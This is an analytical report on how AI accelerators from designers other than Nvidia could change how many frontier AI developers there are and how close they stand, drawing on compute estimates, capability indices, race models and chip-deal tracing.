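# How alternative AI chip supply would change the number and closeness of frontier AI competitors

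## Chip supply, frontier developers and the worry about racing

Accelerators, or AI chips, are processors built for the arithmetic that trains and runs AI models. The American company Nvidia designs most of the world's supply, and Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei design most of the rest. *Alternative chip supply* means accelerators from any designer other than Nvidia, whether customers buy them or rent them through a cloud. Cloud companies now sell third parties chips they originally developed for their own use, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Nvidia's Trillion-Dollar Chip Market Has Friends and Foes Closing In* (2026).

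A *frontier developer* is a company whose best model is at, or close to, the highest measured capability. The number of frontier developers depends on how close a model must be to count. Few companies qualify, partly because few can get enough *compute*, the computing capacity that chips provide for research, training and serving models. If more companies can get compute, more of them may reach the frontier, or the ones already there may become closer in capability. The worry about racing is that a developer with a rival close behind will cut short the testing and other precautions that slow it down.

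### What the chips do, and why developers need so many

A language model is a very large collection of numbers. Training repeatedly passes text through the model, measures its errors, and adjusts the numbers to reduce them. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition on large grids of numbers, and most of those operations can run at the same time. An accelerator therefore has thousands of simple arithmetic units beside very fast memory. Running a finished model, called inference, uses the same arithmetic without adjusting the numbers.

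Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that the compute used to train a frontier language model has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run in its summary, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia's H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a single H100 would need roughly 8,000 years for that run. A hundred thousand of them would need about a month at full speed, and longer in practice because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Developers also need chips for experiments and for answering users, which is why OpenAI was using the equivalent of some 1.7 million H100s by the end of 2025. A single site that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, draws 1.1 gigawatts and cost about $35 billion.

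Because AI chips differ in speed, Epoch AI's public database, *AI Chip Sales*, counts them in H100-equivalents (H100e). It divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's seventh-generation TPU (tensor processing unit) is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. The unit leaves out memory, bandwidth and software maturity, which also affect how much useful work a chip does. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, where raw arithmetic speed is usually the limit.

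### Designing, owning, renting and using

Designing, owning, renting and using AI chips are separate roles that are easy to confuse. At Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Nvidia designed the chips, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) owns them, and Anthropic, a direct competitor of SpaceXAI, rents the whole site for its own models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates the site's capacity at about 300,000 H100e and the rent, including part of a neighbouring data centre, at up to $15 billion a year. Crediting that compute to SpaceXAI instead of Anthropic would distort the comparison between them by about 600,000 H100e, because SpaceXAI's total would be 300,000 too high and Anthropic's 300,000 too low.

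Google fills all four roles. It designs TPUs with the chip company Broadcom, owns most of them, rents many to outsiders, and uses others for its frontier lab, Google DeepMind, and for products such as recommender systems. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their compute from cloud providers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, although OpenAI is now also designing its own chip with Broadcom.

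Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use. By Epoch AI's count, five *hyperscalers*, the companies with the largest cloud data centres (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. They are also Nvidia's main customers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* traces about half of Nvidia's flagship chip revenue in 2023–2025 to them. A chip designer's market share alone is therefore very little evidence of which developers have the chips.

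### How supply has shifted

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's share of cumulative AI compute (the combined speed of all accelerators sold so far) fell from nearly all in early 2022 to about 65% at the end of 2025. Google came second with about 18%.

Much of that fall comes from when each company's chips were added to the data. The series starts with Nvidia alone. Google's TPUs are included from around the beginning of 2023, and chips from AMD, Amazon and Huawei only from 2024, although all three companies had accelerators before then. Nvidia's share of the compute sold, calculated from the rows in Epoch AI's table, drops from about 84% in the last quarter of 2023 to about 62% in the next quarter, when those three companies are added. Its share of the combined Nvidia and Google total barely changed between those two quarters.

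The end of 2025 looks much like the start of 2024. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives shipments for the fourth quarter of 2025, in the same unit:

| Designer | Main accelerators | Shipped, Q4 2025 (H100e) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Hopper and Blackwell GPUs | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | TPU | 976,000 | about 22% |
| AMD | Instinct | 226,000 | about 5% |
| Amazon | Trainium | 221,000 | about 5% |
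| Huawei | Ascend | 132,000 | about 3% |

The estimates for Amazon are the least certain. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records a correction in March 2026 that cut the estimate of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million, a difference of about 740,000 H100 equivalents in a world total of about 20 million. If Amazon is excluded, Nvidia's share of new compute falls slightly, from 72% in early 2024 to 69% at the end of 2025.

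Later figures are similar. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) put Nvidia at about three-fifths of AI computing power in November 2026, down from 65% but within the uncertainty of such estimates. Josh You of Epoch AI, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimated that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to two million H100s and twice the computing power of the quarter before. But that is also about twice Google's figure for the end of 2025, nine months earlier, and Epoch AI finds that the industry's total quarterly additions double about every nine months too. If the other designers kept to that trend, Google still supplied only about a fifth of new compute.

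Nvidia is not shrinking either. Its quarterly revenue reached $96.2 billion in August 2026, according to Semafor's *Nvidia posts blowout quarter amid sustained chip demand* (2026).

The larger change in 2026 is in access to chips. For years, outsiders could use TPUs only in Google's cloud. According to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a newsletter post on Google's chip deals, Oracle will become the first other major cloud to rent them out, starting in 2027, and OpenAI plans to buy them. Martin (2026) reported in *The 10 Hottest AI Chips Of 2026* that customers for AMD's newest accelerator include Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. The accelerator helped AMD's data-centre revenue rise 97% in the third quarter.

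Cost is one reason developers want alternatives to Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI's table lists the H100 at about $25,000 and the TPU v6e, which has nearly the same peak speed, at about $4,000. The H100 figure is what Nvidia's customers pay, while the TPU figure is what Google pays its suppliers, so an outside buyer of TPUs should not expect a sixfold saving. But the gap shows that Google could charge much less than Nvidia and still make money.

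### Two expectations about competition

The worry about racing is that easier access to AI chips would add rivals, narrow the gaps between them and make everyone less careful. Suppose a *trailing developer*, one already competing but behind the leader, cannot get enough Nvidia chips, and Google or Amazon offers it alternatives. It could then train a bigger model and draw closer to the leader. An *entrant*, a company not yet near the frontier, might get closer the same way. A leader that is, say, nine months ahead can spend two months testing a model before release, but if its lead shrinks to three months, the same tests use up most of it. The developers behind it also have reason to hurry, because first place is now within reach.

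The opposite expectation begins with two kinds of control that wider access to chips weakens. The first is that a designer that supplies most of the chips has some say in which developers get ahead. Nvidia has invested tens of billions of dollars in OpenAI, Parekh notes, and in August 2026 agreed to provide more than $100 billion in credit support for an OpenAI data centre built entirely on Nvidia chips. The second is that a developer with a long lead can decide more or less alone how fast the frontier moves.

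Whether alternative chip supply is good news depends on who would otherwise have been in control and what they would have done with that control. If the leading company would have hurried anyway, or used its position to gather power, the world loses little when rivals catch up. If it would have stopped to test, cheap and plentiful chips for its rivals remove the lead that made it the only developer able to slow down. People who welcome alternative supply and people who fear it may therefore agree on all the facts about chips and disagree only about how far to trust a leader.

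They also share an assumption, that the new chips reach someone other than the leader. It may be false.

### The chain from chips to pace

Both expectations depend on four steps, any of which could fail. First, new supply has to reach particular developers and change the ratio between their compute. Second, that change has to alter the *capability gap*, the distance between their best models measured in index points or months of progress. Third, the change in the gap has to affect how much each developer gains from taking care. Fourth, those incentives have to change the pace.

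Alternative chips may not produce more or closer frontier competitors if they replace Nvidia's chips instead of adding to them. Competing designs depend on the same few factories. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found that a single firm performs close to 90% of the advanced packaging that current accelerators require, the step that joins processor and memory, and that three firms make essentially all the high-bandwidth memory. When packaging is the limit, a new TPU may use capacity that would have gone to an Nvidia GPU. Buildings to house the chips can also be the limit. Millward (2026), in *Broadcom Q3 Results*, reported that Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said the company could "ship significantly more" but wondered whether customers would deploy the chips on time.

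Who receives the chips matters more than how many there are. If a leader has two million H100e and a rival has one million, the ratio is 2 to 1. Another million would bring the rival level if it all went to the rival, but would widen the ratio to 3 to 1 if it all went to the leader. If both increased their holdings by 50%, the ratio would stay at 2 to 1. Alternative supply can therefore widen a lead as easily as narrow it, and the leaders have the most money to spend on the extra chips.

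A smaller compute ratio may not shrink the capability gap by much, because researchers' skill, training methods and data also matter, and a developer may use its new chips to serve customers instead of building a better model. A narrower gap changes behaviour only if developers notice it and care more about being first than about competing concerns, such as customers' demand for reliable products, legal liability, or their own fear of an accident. Developers that want to go faster may also lack the electricity to do so.

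### Race models and Nash equilibrium

The link between gaps and incentives is the hardest to observe, because companies seldom disclose that they have skipped a test. Researchers study it with *race models*, mathematical models in which several teams compete to build a powerful AI system first and each chooses how much care to take. More care makes a disaster less likely, but it also slows the team down and gives its rivals a better chance of winning. The modeller specifies how much winning is worth, how bad it is for a team if a rival wins, and how bad a disaster would be, then works out how much care each team would take.

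"What the teams would choose" usually means a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no competitor would gain by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. For example, when everyone else drives on the right, no driver gains by switching to the left. A game can have more than one equilibrium, since everyone driving on the left is also an equilibrium.

An equilibrium can also be bad for everyone in it. Suppose two evenly matched developers can each run their full safety tests or cut them short. If both run the full tests, they stay level and the danger is low. But either could probably finish first by cutting its tests alone, and if the prize is tempting enough, both will cut them. Neither then gains by returning to full testing alone, because it would lose the race and still face the danger from its rival, even though both would prefer that both run the full tests.

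Full testing by both teams can also be an equilibrium if a disaster would hurt the winner badly enough, or if second place is nearly as good as first. Each team then does best to test fully as long as it expects the other to. The simplest race models don't include chips, so an analyst represents a change in chip supply by changing the number of teams or the size of the lead. A more crowded or closer race makes teams less careful in some of these models, but not in all of them.

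## Counting frontier competitors and measuring the gap between them

To judge what new chips would change, an analyst first needs to know how many developers are at the frontier now and how far apart they are. Both numbers depend on which capability index the analyst uses, how close to the top counts as the frontier, whether the analyst measures distance in points or months, and how the analyst treats models that developers use internally but have not released. With figures from the second half of 2026, defensible choices give between two and seven frontier developers.

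### Which index

A benchmark is a set of test tasks with a scoring rule. A single benchmark is a poor way to rank developers, because models have uneven strengths and the best ones eventually score near 100% on any fixed test. Analysts therefore rely on measures that combine many results, and the three best known work in different ways.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, borrows a method from school testing called item response theory. It gives each model one number for capability, C, and each benchmark two numbers, a difficulty D and a slope s. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then

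score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50% on it. If the test's slope is 0.1, a model 10 points above the difficulty should score 73% and a model 10 points below it 27%. Epoch AI fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to match the models' actual scores as closely as possible. It can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link their tests. The scale has no natural zero, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

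Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, takes a weighted average instead. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version of its Intelligence Index combines nine evaluations in four categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. Each category has a weight of 25%, chosen by people. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) objects that such an average ignores how hard each test is. The analyst treats the index as a measure of everyday usefulness. The ECI handles difficulty better but needs results from enough benchmarks before it can score a model, so it had no score for the Chinese model Kimi K3 when that model came out in July 2026, while Artificial Analysis had one the same day.

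On the website Arena, visitors type a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players, in which only the difference between two models' ratings matters. A 25-point lead means voters should prefer the higher-rated model about 54% of the time, and a 100-point lead means about 64%.

Of the three, the ECI is best for measuring lags over several years, and the Artificial Analysis index is best for counting developers this month. Arena is mainly evidence about which differences ordinary users notice.

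### Where the frontier ends

In July 2026, four companies released new flagship models within eight days. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reports that the number of companies scoring above 50 points on its index rose from two to six in six weeks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 stayed in first place, but its lead shrank from four points to one.

The table applies several cut-offs to those scores, to the late-November scores on Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, and to the Arena votes for 16–22 November published by IT Home (2026), a Chinese technology site.

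| Measure | Cut-off | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, July | within 1 point of the leader | 2: Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Artificial Analysis, July | within 5 points | 3: also Moonshot AI |
| Artificial Analysis, July | within 9 points | 6: also SpaceXAI, Z AI, Meta |
| Artificial Analysis, November | within 5 points | 3: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google |
| Artificial Analysis, November | within 9 points | 3: the same |
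| Artificial Analysis, November | within 20 points | 5: also Meta, Moonshot AI |
| Arena, November | within 25 points | 3: Google, Meta, Anthropic |

With a tight cut-off, almost every count includes three developers, but not always the same three. Google was in none of the July counts but ranked third in November, scoring 61 to Anthropic's 65 and OpenAI's 62. OpenAI ranked second on the tests, although none of its models made Arena's top ten.

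The looser cut-off, nine points, is less stable. It included six companies in July and three in November, but much of that drop comes from a change in the tests rather than a fall in competition.

### What a change of tests does

Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the gap between the best model overall and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12 when it replaced its index on 27 October 2026. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run them. The increase came from the change of index, since the models themselves had not changed.

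The size of the new gap depends heavily on two of the nine evaluations. On HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 expert-written questions, the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 68% and the best open-weight entry, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 37%. At a weight of 10%, that difference adds about 3 points to the gap. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests scientific work on a computer, the scores were 59% and 34%, which adds nearly 4 more points at a weight of 15%. Removing both evaluations and scaling the other weights up to total 100% would reduce the gap to about 7 points. On another of the nine, a test of general command-line work, Kimi K3.1 Pro beat every model that Artificial Analysis measured.

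The gap may be wider because followers tune their models to published tests. Evaluations with private questions or answers make up 60% of the new version's weight, and Epoch AI also finds that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks. But private tests can't fully explain the wider gap, because it is among the widest on HLE-Diamond, which is public. Harder tests also separate models that had similar scores near the top of the easier ones.

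The 12-point gap was between the leader and Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot AI had not yet released. The best model with downloadable weights scored 32, which was 26 points behind the leader. By late November, Anthropic's newest model had reached 65 while Kimi K3.1 Pro stayed at 46. The gap had grown from 3 points to 19 in about a month, with 9 points of the increase coming from the new tests and 7 from the new leader.

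The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked* reported that the same thing had happened in January, when a new version of the index cut the top score from 73 to 50. Raschka (2026), who keeps a public gallery of model designs, therefore stores the old and new scores separately and warns that comparing them can make a change in the tests look like a change in the models. A nine-point cut-off does not represent the same gap in July as it does in November.

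A model's score also depends on how much computation it spends on each answer, which developers let users choose. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest setting and 58 at its highest, a wider gap than the one between first and fifth place in the November count. A comparison therefore has to run every model at its maximum setting or at a similar cost.

### Releases come in jumps

A developer's measured capability stays flat for weeks or months and then jumps. In early September 2026, Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported that Google's best model ranked tenth on the Artificial Analysis index and that Google had still not released the flagship it promised for June. On 30 September, Google released Gemini 4 Argon, and Artificial Analysis announced that Google was back among the top three.

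A count on 3 September would have excluded Google, but a count four weeks later would have included it, even though Google had presumably been working on the better model all along. One remedy is to count every developer that has had a model within the cut-off at any time in the past six months. With a nine-point cut-off, that rule gives seven developers for late November, the six from July plus Google. It better indicates which developers could be in contention after the next round of releases, but it keeps a company on the list for a while after it has fallen behind.

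### From points to months

A lead measured in points is awkward for thinking about a race, because a developer deciding whether to spend another eight weeks on testing needs to know its lead in weeks. The usual way to convert points to time is to find when the frontier score last equaled the follower's current score.

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, on 20 April 2026. Epoch AI scores it at 151.6 on the ECI, about 6 points below GPT-5.4 Pro, the best American model released by then, which scored 157.7. The frontier passed 151.6 in mid-November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro at 153.5, so Kimi K2.6 was five months behind. Three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. This widened the gap to nearly 8 points, although Kimi K2.6 was only three days further behind in time.

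Epoch AI ran this comparison for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. On average, open-weight models were four months and 8 points behind (90% confidence interval 7 to 11 points).

The four-month estimate depends on a lenient rule. Because ECI scores are uncertain, Epoch AI resampled the benchmark results many times, refitted the index each time, and counted an open-weight model as level with an older frontier model if it scored higher in at least 5% of the refits. If the open-weight model's best estimate must be higher than the frontier model's, the average lag rises to six months. A rough check also supports the longer figure. scaling01 estimates that OpenAI's scores have been rising by about 14 ECI points a year and those of Anthropic's released models by about 18. At those rates, gaining 8 points takes between five and seven months.

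Chinese models have trailed the frontier by more than open-weight models have, measured over a longer period. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States and that Chinese models were 7 months behind on average, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The best open-weight models of early 2026 were Chinese, so the two groups now overlap, but their average lags cover different years. In 2023 and 2024, some of the strongest open-weight models were American, including Meta's Llama series, which kept the open-weight lag short while Chinese developers were further behind.

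The choice of index can matter more than the choice of rule. When Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, scaling01 measured it as about a month and a half behind the American frontier on Artificial Analysis's index. On the ECI, it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind, with a score of 155.5 that scaling01 calculated from the benchmark results available then. A three-month cut-off would therefore count Moonshot AI as a frontier developer on one index but not on the other. The difference fits the pattern in the October change of tests, because the July version of Artificial Analysis's index gave heavy weight to coding and computer-use tasks, which Kimi K3 was good at. OpenAI and Anthropic's lead was much clearer on hard mathematics, where Kimi K3 did worse than an OpenAI model seven months older.

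A backward-looking lag leaves out the forward-looking gap, which is how long rivals will need to match the leader's current model. This gap matters most to the leader, and it can be much longer. Extending the Chinese trend forward, scaling01 expected Chinese models to match Claude Mythos Preview in about March 2027, eleven months after Anthropic announced that model in April 2026. The 90% range was roughly nine to fourteen months. The forecast assumes that progress on both sides continues as before, and a large change in who gets chips would undermine that assumption. The forward-looking gap is still the right quantity for judging how much time a leader can spend on safety without losing its lead. Analysts use the backward-looking lag as a stand-in because they can measure it.

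### Followers that learn from leaders

Some of the catching up depends on the leaders' own models. In *distillation*, a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, or uses the stronger model to grade the weaker model's answers. Anthropic has reported several times that it traced such activity to Chinese developers, and scaling01 expects that at least part of their progress comes from it, though how large a part is unknown. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) treats the effectiveness and cost of distillation as an open question.

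Distillation lets a follower close some of the gap without the computing power that the leader needed to open it, so a narrower gap in 2026 is weak evidence that the follower got more chips. It also makes the follower dependent on the leader, because a company can't copy from a model it has no access to. Such a company can get close to released models quickly, but its scores are poor evidence of whether it could get in front. An analyst who reads a two-month lag as "two months from taking the lead" assumes that the last two months are as easy to close as the earlier ones.

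*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which a leading company finds a new way to improve models and jumps ahead, then others work out what it did, partly through distillation, and close the gap. The paper divides the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and uses separate benchmarks for each. It finds that in each era, open-weight models took about half as long as in the previous one to match the era's first closed model.

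That finding is compatible with a lag that doesn't shrink, because matching the first model of an era is easier than matching the current leader, which is more capable by then. The average lag reported by Epoch AI rose slightly, from three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026. If Cloutier and colleagues are right about the cycle, part of that increase may only reflect where in the cycle each period fell.

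### Models the public never sees

These measures cover only models that outsiders can test, and sometimes the best model isn't one of them. Anthropic's staff could use Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and Anthropic announced it on 7 April. scaling01 estimates its ECI score at 161, with a 90% range of 158 to 166. In March, the best public models from OpenAI and Google scored 157.7 and 156.6, and Anthropic's best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 155.3. Ranking the companies by their public models would have put Anthropic third, while its staff may already have had the strongest model of the three. The public got a comparable model, Claude Fable 5, only in June.

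Even that release was brief at first. When Artificial Analysis (2026) updated its index in mid-June, Fable 5 led by four points but was unavailable, and the best available model was an older one from the same company.

The version that Anthropic's staff had in February may have been weaker than the one it announced in April, as scaling01 notes. OpenAI and Google may also have had unreleased models, which nobody outside the companies could rank. Public figures understate the lead of whichever developer holds back most. American companies also spend longer on safety testing, which scaling01 thinks could hide another month of their lead over Chinese companies.

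The choice of models to compare depends on the purpose of the analysis. Internal models determine who would finish first, but a rival can respond only to what it knows, which is mostly the public ranking plus any leaks or boasts. An analyst interested in incentives should therefore start from the public gap, then ask how the answer would change if the leader were secretly three or four months further ahead.

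### Has the gap closed?

The best-known claims of convergence come from Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*. It claims that the gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed" and that the leading companies are converging with one another. The evidence for the second claim is considerably better than for the first.

Stanford HAI uses Arena ratings from March 2026, when the best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese one had 1,464. It expresses this 39-point difference as 2.7%. But Arena's zero point is arbitrary, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would cut the percentage to 1.6% without changing any of the predicted votes. With a 39-point difference, voters should prefer the American model about 56% of the time. In the November votes, the best American model had 1,527 points and the best Chinese one, in 22nd place, had 1,488, which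 is again a difference of 39.

Models with nearly equal Arena ratings can also differ widely in capability. In November, Claude Fable 5 had 1,504 points on Arena and Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503, a difference well inside the margin of error. On the ECI, Fable 5 is about 5 points ahead, which equals roughly four months of progress, and Anthropic released the two models about four months apart. Both models can probably answer most visitors' questions well, so the votes depend on style, length and tone. Stanford HAI itself cites research suggesting that companies can raise their Arena ratings by adapting to the site.

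Chinese developers seem to have nearly caught up on everyday questions but to remain several months behind on difficult work. Difficult work matters more here because it includes the research and engineering that would let one developer get far ahead of the others.

The leading companies are closer together than they were a year earlier. Stanford HAI found the top four (Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI) within 25 Arena points of one another in March 2026, compared with a 97-point spread among the previous year's top four. On this point, other tests give similar results. In late April, the best released models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta were within about 4 ECI points, or three months of progress, of one another. On the Artificial Analysis index, three companies were within two points of one another in January, and three were within four points in November.

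Their exact order means much less. In Epoch AI's data for the comparison with China, Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by 154.0 to 152.0. In the data for its later comparison of open and closed models, which included more benchmark results, GPT-5.2 led by 153.7 to 153.5, though neither model had changed. For much of 2026, only one or two points separated first place from second, and a lead that small is not enough for an analyst to treat as a real advantage.

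## Finding out who receives the new chips

Because the leading companies are so close together, the effect of new chip supply depends mostly on which developer gets it. Market shares don't show who that is, so an analyst has to trace each deal to the developer that uses the chips, then decide whether the deal strengthens the leader, a trailing developer or an entrant.

### From a deal to its user

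Anthropic's lease of TPUs shows how many steps it can take to trace chips to their user. Google designs the chips with Broadcom. A company that exists only to buy these chips and lease them to Anthropic pays for them with borrowed money. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors used the filings of four other companies to piece together about $35 billion of that company's debt, of which Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion.

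The tracing takes five steps:

1. Find the company that will run its own models on the chips, and ignore buyers that only own or finance them.
2. Convert the deal into H100e, with a date. Many deals give only electrical power. On Epoch AI's estimates for late 2025, a gigawatt of computing equipment is about 750,000 H100e if the chips are Amazon's Trainium2 and about 980,000 if they are a mix of Nvidia GPUs and TPUs. "Up to" figures are ceilings, and chips can take weeks or months to start work after delivery.
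3. Subtract the same compute from any developer that gave it up.
4. Look up the recipient's rank on a capability index when the chips start work.
5. Estimate what the recipient would have had without the deal. If it would have rented as many Nvidia GPUs instead, the deal changed its supplier but not its position.

The answer can depend on the date used in step 4. In April 2026, Anthropic agreed with Google and Broadcom to take several gigawatts of TPUs, starting in 2027. Anthropic's best public model had ranked third in March, so the deal looked like help for a trailing developer. By November, Anthropic was first, and if it is still first when the chips arrive, they will strengthen the leader.

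### How much compute each developer uses

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has the best public estimates of AI chip use. They cover chips used for research, training and serving models, regardless of who owns the chips.

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100e, median) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
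| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians for the five developers add up to 6.1 million H100e. If chips take one quarter to install, Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100e were running worldwide at the time, and the five developers' share would be 38%. If installation takes two quarters, about 12 million were running and the share would be close to half, although slower installation would also lower the estimates for Google and Meta. Epoch AI concludes that the five probably used less than half.

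Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that the five hyperscalers own 71% of the world's AI compute, but much of it never reaches a frontier developer. Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's total, but their frontier labs probably use only around half of that. Entrants are therefore not held back by existing frontier developers using all the chips.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how each row was estimated, which affects how much to trust it. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. To estimate the number of chips, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's mix matches what Nvidia had been selling a few months earlier, and divides the capacity by the power each type of chip draws in its server. It allows a 10% chance that the 1.9 gigawatts include cooling and other building loads, which would mean fewer chips.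 A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million H100e, close to the main estimate.

The figure for Anthropic is less direct. It starts from a memo OpenAI wrote for its own investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that 52% of this power went to Trainium2 chips, which provide 754 H100e per megawatt, and the rest to Nvidia chips and TPUs, which provide 977. The weighted average is about 865 H100e per megawatt, so about 1,377 megawatts gives 1.19 million H100e.

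OpenAI has a motive to make its rival Anthropic look small, and other evidence on Anthropic conflicts. Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was $6.8 billion, only 42% of OpenAI's, while its power according to the memo was almost three-quarters of OpenAI's. Scaling OpenAI's compute by the spending ratio would give Anthropic about 730,000 H100e. But Epoch AI estimates that two Amazon sites, in Indiana and Mississippi, supplied Anthropic with 500,000 to 700,000 H100e of Trainium alone, and Anthropic also rented many TPUs and Nvidia chips. The higher figure, based on the memo's power ratio, is therefore more plausible. Anthropic's bill may have been small because much of its capacity arrived late in the year and its chips were cheaper.

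Google's total chip stock is easier to estimate than Google DeepMind's share of it. Google owned about 5 million H100e, of which Epoch AI assumes 69% were running. Google's finance chief has said about half of the company's machine-learning compute serves its cloud business. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind's models used 35% of that half and 57% of the other, or 46% overall, but calls parts of this guesswork. It uses a similar method for Meta, assigning Meta's AI lab about 52% of the chips the company had running and adding a small amount of rented compute.

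SpaceXAI has the narrowest range because its parent company has published the number of chips at its main sites. The documentation gives SpaceXAI's median as 635,000, slightly higher than the figure in the table.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind could easily be in the opposite order. The ranges for OpenAI and Anthropic overlap too, but Epoch AI is almost certain that OpenAI had more, partly because OpenAI raised about 50% more money than Anthropic in 2025.

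### Where the alternative chips went

Anthropic has received more alternative chips than any other developer outside Google. Epoch AI's figures imply that Anthropic was using more than half of Amazon's Trainium2 capacity at the end of 2025. About 700,000 of the chips were at the Indiana site, which added computing capacity equivalent to about 200,000 H100s in the first half of 2026.

Anthropic's compute also grew fastest. Epoch AI estimates that it rose from 209,000 H100e at the end of 2024 to 1.19 million at the end of 2025, a factor of 5.7. The factor was 4.5 for OpenAI, 4.0 for Meta's lab, 3.8 for Google DeepMind and 3.0 for SpaceXAI. OpenAI therefore had 1.8 times as much compute as Anthropic at the start of the period and 1.5 times as much at the end, while its lead over SpaceXAI, which relied on Nvidia, grew from 1.9 times to 2.8 times.

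Part of Anthropic's apparent gain may come from a change of method, because Epoch AI based the 2024 figure on spending and the 2025 figure on power. Anthropic's spending rose from 37% of OpenAI's in 2024 to 42% in 2025, a much smaller gain. On either measure, alternative supply in 2025 mostly strengthened a developer that trailed OpenAI in compute, and the gap narrowed.

Anthropic's newer deals are much larger. The investment firm InterCapital lists up to 5 gigawatts from Amazon over ten years for more than $100 billion, and about 3.5 gigawatts of TPUs between 2027 and 2031. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026) reported another deal in July.

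AMD's largest announced customers are OpenAI and Meta. Each has committed to 6 gigawatts of AMD chips, according to Peake's *AI Chip Architectures*. For OpenAI, that is about three times the capacity it had from all suppliers at the end of 2025, though the chips will arrive over several years and only if there is enough packaging, memory and electricity. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI used no significant amount of AMD hardware in 2025. Meta already owned AMD chips equivalent to about 458,000 H100s, a fifth of its total, but it also runs recommender systems, so its frontier lab may not have had many of these chips.

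Alternative designers are mostly selling to the same few companies as Nvidia, and the overlap is growing. Peake notes that OpenAI also serves models on chips from Cerebras, a smaller American designer. OpenAI has agreed to use Trainium too. The Tom's Hardware article *Google's TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* reported in October 2026 that Meta was serving models on TPUs.

Alternative chips could still help smaller developers indirectly. Every Trainium chip that Anthropic uses may leave an Nvidia GPU for someone else, which should make GPUs cheaper to rent. Rental prices nevertheless rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI thinks Anthropic and OpenAI were the likely cause. Prices might have risen further without Trainium and TPUs, but smaller developers still paid more than the year before.

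### When a trailing developer rents out its chips

SpaceX agreed in May 2026 to rent Colossus 1 to Anthropic. The deal covered 325,000 Nvidia chips, including some at a neighbouring site, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic picks Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs to lead its IPO*. It gave a stronger rival the use of a trailing developer's chips. SpaceX's own lab, SpaceXAI, had the least compute of the five developers, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of both OpenAI and SpaceX a few weeks after the deal.

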